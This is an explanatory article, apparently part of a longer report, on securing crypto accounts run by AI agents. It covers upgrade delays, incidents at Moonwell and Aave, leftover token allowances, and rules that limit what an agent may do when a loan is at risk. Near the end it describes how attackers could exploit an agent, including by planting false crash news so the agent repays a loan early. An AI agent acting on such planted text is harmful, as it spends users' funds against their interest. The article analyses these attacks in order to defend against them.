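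*The Dark Side of Upgrades* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2025) examines 37 upgrade-related security incidents involving more than $400 million. In 14 of them, someone used an upgrade to insert malicious code, causing losses of $115 million. Wallets are a particular concern because thousands of accounts can use the same code. On Ethereum, 65,196 upgraded contracts shared only 7,123 sequences of versions. Upgrades are also hard to see because the main public block explorers failed to recognise 64,273 of the 83,085 upgraded contracts in the study.

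An attacker who steals the administrator key to an upgradeable contract can replace its code without finding a flaw in it. *A Large-Scale Exploratory Study on the Proxy Pattern in Ethereum* (2025) describes how an attacker did this to PAID Network and could then create and destroy the project's tokens at will. *Definition and Detection of Centralization Defects in Smart Contracts* (2024) classes both control by a single key and the lack of a timelock as defects. A timelock makes administrators wait between announcing a change and carrying it out. In the running example, an operator who keeps the power to upgrade the account can delete the 100 USDC cap, and the exchange's administrator could replace the exchange's code and take the 700 USDC allowance.

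### What a delay protects

The Starknet agent account lets the owner revoke every session key immediately. To replace the account's code, the owner schedules a new version, waits, and then carries out the upgrade. The owner can cancel during the wait. By contrast, an older standard account from OpenZeppelin, a widely used contract library, lists no waiting period among its upgrade requirements.

The Starknet account's default delay is 300 seconds, which is long enough for a monitoring program to react but not for an owner who is asleep. A delay protects users only if it is longer than the time they need to notice the change and withdraw their money, so someone who checks the account once a day needs more than 24 hours. The account also has a function that changes the delay, and Starknet Agentic doesn't mention a minimum delay or a waiting period before a new one takes effect. Without those,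 someone with the owner's key could first set the delay to zero.

That person could also send the money away, since the owner's key has full authority. The delay on this account therefore mainly protects an owner who has scheduled a bad upgrade by mistake or been tricked into it. A delay is much more useful when whoever can upgrade the code, such as a wallet company or an exchange, can't otherwise take the funds, because users can then withdraw their funds or cancel their allowances before the new code takes effect.

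### When a repair has to wait

In February 2026, a routine change at Moonwell, a lending service, left out one multiplication and valued cbETH, a token representing staked ether, at $1.12 instead of about $2,200. Rekt's *Moonwell* reports that the risk manager cut the cap on borrowing cbETH to almost nothing within four minutes. Liquidations continued because correcting the price took five days of voting and waiting. Liquidators seized 1,096 cbETH, worth about $2.4 million, and Moonwell was left with $1.78 million in unpaid loans. Rekt gives 1,096 both as the amount seized before the cap changed and as the total, so the five-day wait may have added little to the loss. A check that rejected implausible prices would have helped more than a faster upgrade.

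Delays also complicate ordinary repairs. *Contract upgrade delay decision FWSS and PDPVerifier*, a 2026 planning document for two data-storage contracts, describes an urgent fix in May 2026. The team had to announce an exact future time for the upgrade, and the announcement failed because the people signing it were slightly uncoordinated.

An upgrade delay needs a maximum as well as a minimum, because a malicious administrator could otherwise set a delay long enough to block upgrades permanently. In *Malicious upgradable admin can permanently brick contract upgradeability*, danvinci_20 (2025) reports that a contract library set no maximum on its upgrade delay. The largest possible value, 2^64 − 1, is about 585 billion years if the contract counts in seconds.

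Developers could exempt a return to the previous version of the code from the upgrade delay, but Wang and colleagues found 1,867 upgrades that reused earlier code and warn that this can bring back old flaws. A personal smart account rarely needs this exemption, because an owner who discovers a flaw in a spending rule can revoke the agent's key and move the money without waiting for new code. A lending service can't move everyone's money out so easily, so a long delay does more harm there. It can still let an emergency team lower caps immediately while making every increase wait.

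### Money that returns after a stop

Token allowances that remain after an agent is stopped can expose money the user adds later. In *Slow Cleanup, Fast Extraction*, Sheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) followed 403 token approvals for 30 days after six security incidents. Half of the 44 allowances they tracked for the trading service Unibot were still in place about five and a half hours after the public warning. One wallet bought its tokens back twice during the incident, and the money left again after 60 and 84 seconds.

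A leftover allowance isn't always dangerous. After 30 days, 97 of the accounts still had both an allowance and a balance, but Sheng and colleagues found evidence that developers had closed the route the attackers used for all of them. Before adding funds, a user who stops an agent should clear its allowances or confirm that developers have made such a fix.

### Why a stop can cost the user collateral

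The user in the running example never borrows. Suppose another user deposits 10 ether at $2,500 each and borrows 16,000 USDC. The lending contract counts 80 per cent of the deposit's value toward the loan, a share called the liquidation threshold. If *C* is the value of the deposit and *D* the debt, the safety ratio is

*H* = 0.8 × *C* / *D* = 0.8 × 25,000 / 16,000 = 1.25.

Liquidation begins when *H* falls below 1. With 10 ether and a debt of $16,000, this happens when the price of ether drops below 16,000 / (0.8 × 10) = $2,000.

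At $2,050, the ratio is 1.025. To restore it to 1.25, the agent must repay $2,880, reducing the debt to 0.8 × 20,500 / 1.25 = $13,120. A spending cap of $500 per day would spread the repayment over six days. After the first $500, liquidation would begin at $1,937.50, 5.5 per cent below $2,050. Full repayment would lower the liquidation price to $1,640, 20 per cent below $2,050. Restoring the ratio by depositing more ether instead would take $4,500.

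A pause would allow neither. Suppose a liquidator may repay half the loan and take collateral worth 5 per cent more than the repayment. With ether at $2,000, the user would lose 4.2 ether to cancel $8,000 of debt, a penalty of $400. Chiu and Danisman (2026), in *DeFi Lending*, found that liquidations on Aave come in concentrated waves, so an agent is most likely to need a large repayment when fees are high and many other borrowers are making them too.

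Lending services have already had to distinguish between different ways of stopping activity. Aave's *Frozen Markets and Reserves* lists which actions remain possible when the service freezes or pauses a market.

| Action | Frozen | Paused |
|---|---|---|
| Supply or borrow | No | No |
| Repay | Yes | No |
| Withdraw | Yes | No |
| Liquidate | Yes | No |

A full pause on a user's account is more dangerous than a pause at the lender. A pause at Aave stops both borrowers and liquidators, but a user who pauses their own account blocks their own repayments while liquidators can still act.

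Even a pause by the lender becomes dangerous when it ends, because the price may have fallen in the meantime. After Aave paused some of its markets in November 2023, its risk advisers recommended giving borrowers with ether loans three hours to repay without facing liquidation, according to *Aave v2/v3 security incident 04/11/2023* (2023). Aave's developers later built such a grace period into the software, as BGD Labs' *BGD. Aave v3.1 and Aave Origin* describes. An agent limited to $500 per day could not have repaid $2,880 in those three hours.

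### Unequal permissions

The remedy is to put fewer restrictions on actions that reduce the user's risk than on actions that increase it. Existing contracts offer precedents. An Aave proposal reproduced by Goverland shut down the service's first version by disabling everything except liquidation, repayment and withdrawal. Maple's *Emergency Pause* describes a lending service that can pause everything except a named function. Chainlink's *PausePolicy*, by contrast, rejects every transaction while it is active, which would make it a poor way to stop an agent whose account has a loan.

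For the borrower above, the account's code could apply these rules.

| Action | While the agent is running | After the user stops it |
|---|---|---|
| Repay the user's own loan | $500 per day, or enough to restore a ratio of 1.25 once it falls below 1.10 | The same |
| Return USDC to the owner | Any amount not needed for the loan | The same |
| Withdraw collateral | Only if the ratio stays above 1.25 | Only when the loan is fully repaid |
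| Borrow | Up to $500 per day | Blocked |
| Pay outsiders | Up to $500 per day | Blocked |

At $2,050, the first rule permits exactly the $2,880 the loan needs. At $2,500, it permits no more than the usual $500.

These rules help only if somebody can still use them. Stopping the agent by deleting its only key also removes the permission to repay. The user can give a monitoring service a second key that can only repay the loan and return funds, but the Starknet account's emergency function revokes all session keys at once, including that one. The account also needs enough USDC to repay the loan. Chiu and Danisman note that many Aave users borrow repeatedly against what they have already borrowed. Such a user may have no spare cash, so the agent would have to withdraw collateral, sell it and repay in several rounds, which the rules in the table don't allow.

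### How an attacker could use the exits

Aave lets one account repay another's debt. If the rule that lets an agent repay loans doesn't specify the borrower, an attacker can take out a loan, have the agent repay it, and then withdraw the collateral. The user loses money through a function they thought was safe, so the code must limit repayments to a specific lending contract, token and borrower.

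An attacker could also plant false news of a crash to make the agent repay too early. Repaying the user's own loan doesn't reduce their net worth, but it uses up their cash. If the agent repaid all $16,000 and could borrow only $500 per day, it would take 32 days to get the cash back. The rule in the table prevents this because the account reads the ratio from the lending contract, where planted text can't change it.

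Selling collateral to fund the repayment is riskier. At $2,050, restoring the ratio would require selling $8,000 of ether, or about 3.9 ether. If the price then returned to $2,500 without reaching $2,000, the user would be about $1,756 worse off than if the agent had done nothing. If the price reached $2,000 first, doing nothing would have led to the liquidation above, which would have cost $2,500 by the same measure. Neither selling nor waiting is always right, and an attacker could profit from the sale through a sandwich attack. By default, the agent should therefore repay from cash and ask the user before selling.

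The ratio can also be wrong. Miller (2026) reports in *Aave's Oracle Incident Causes $26 Million in Liquidations* that Aave priced one token 2.85 per cent too low in March 2026, which led to about $26 million in liquidations. Repaying early would still have protected borrowers, because Aave used the same false price to decide whom to liquidate. After an error like Moonwell's, however, borrowers could owe money on loans whose collateral was already gone. An agent that kept repaying would spend the user's cash without saving any collateral, so the rule should also require that enough collateral remains to justify the payment.

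Returning funds is safe only if the address belongs to the owner and has no dangerous allowances. The Unibot victim lost money within minutes of getting it back. Changing the return address should require a delay. Returning too much can also hurt the borrower. A manipulated agent could send all the USDC back to the owner just before the price fell, leaving nothing for the repayment. While the loan is open, the agent should have to leave a reserve in the account, and only the owner should be able to withdraw it. For this borrower, $2,880 would cover a price fall to $2,050, and a deeper fall would need more.
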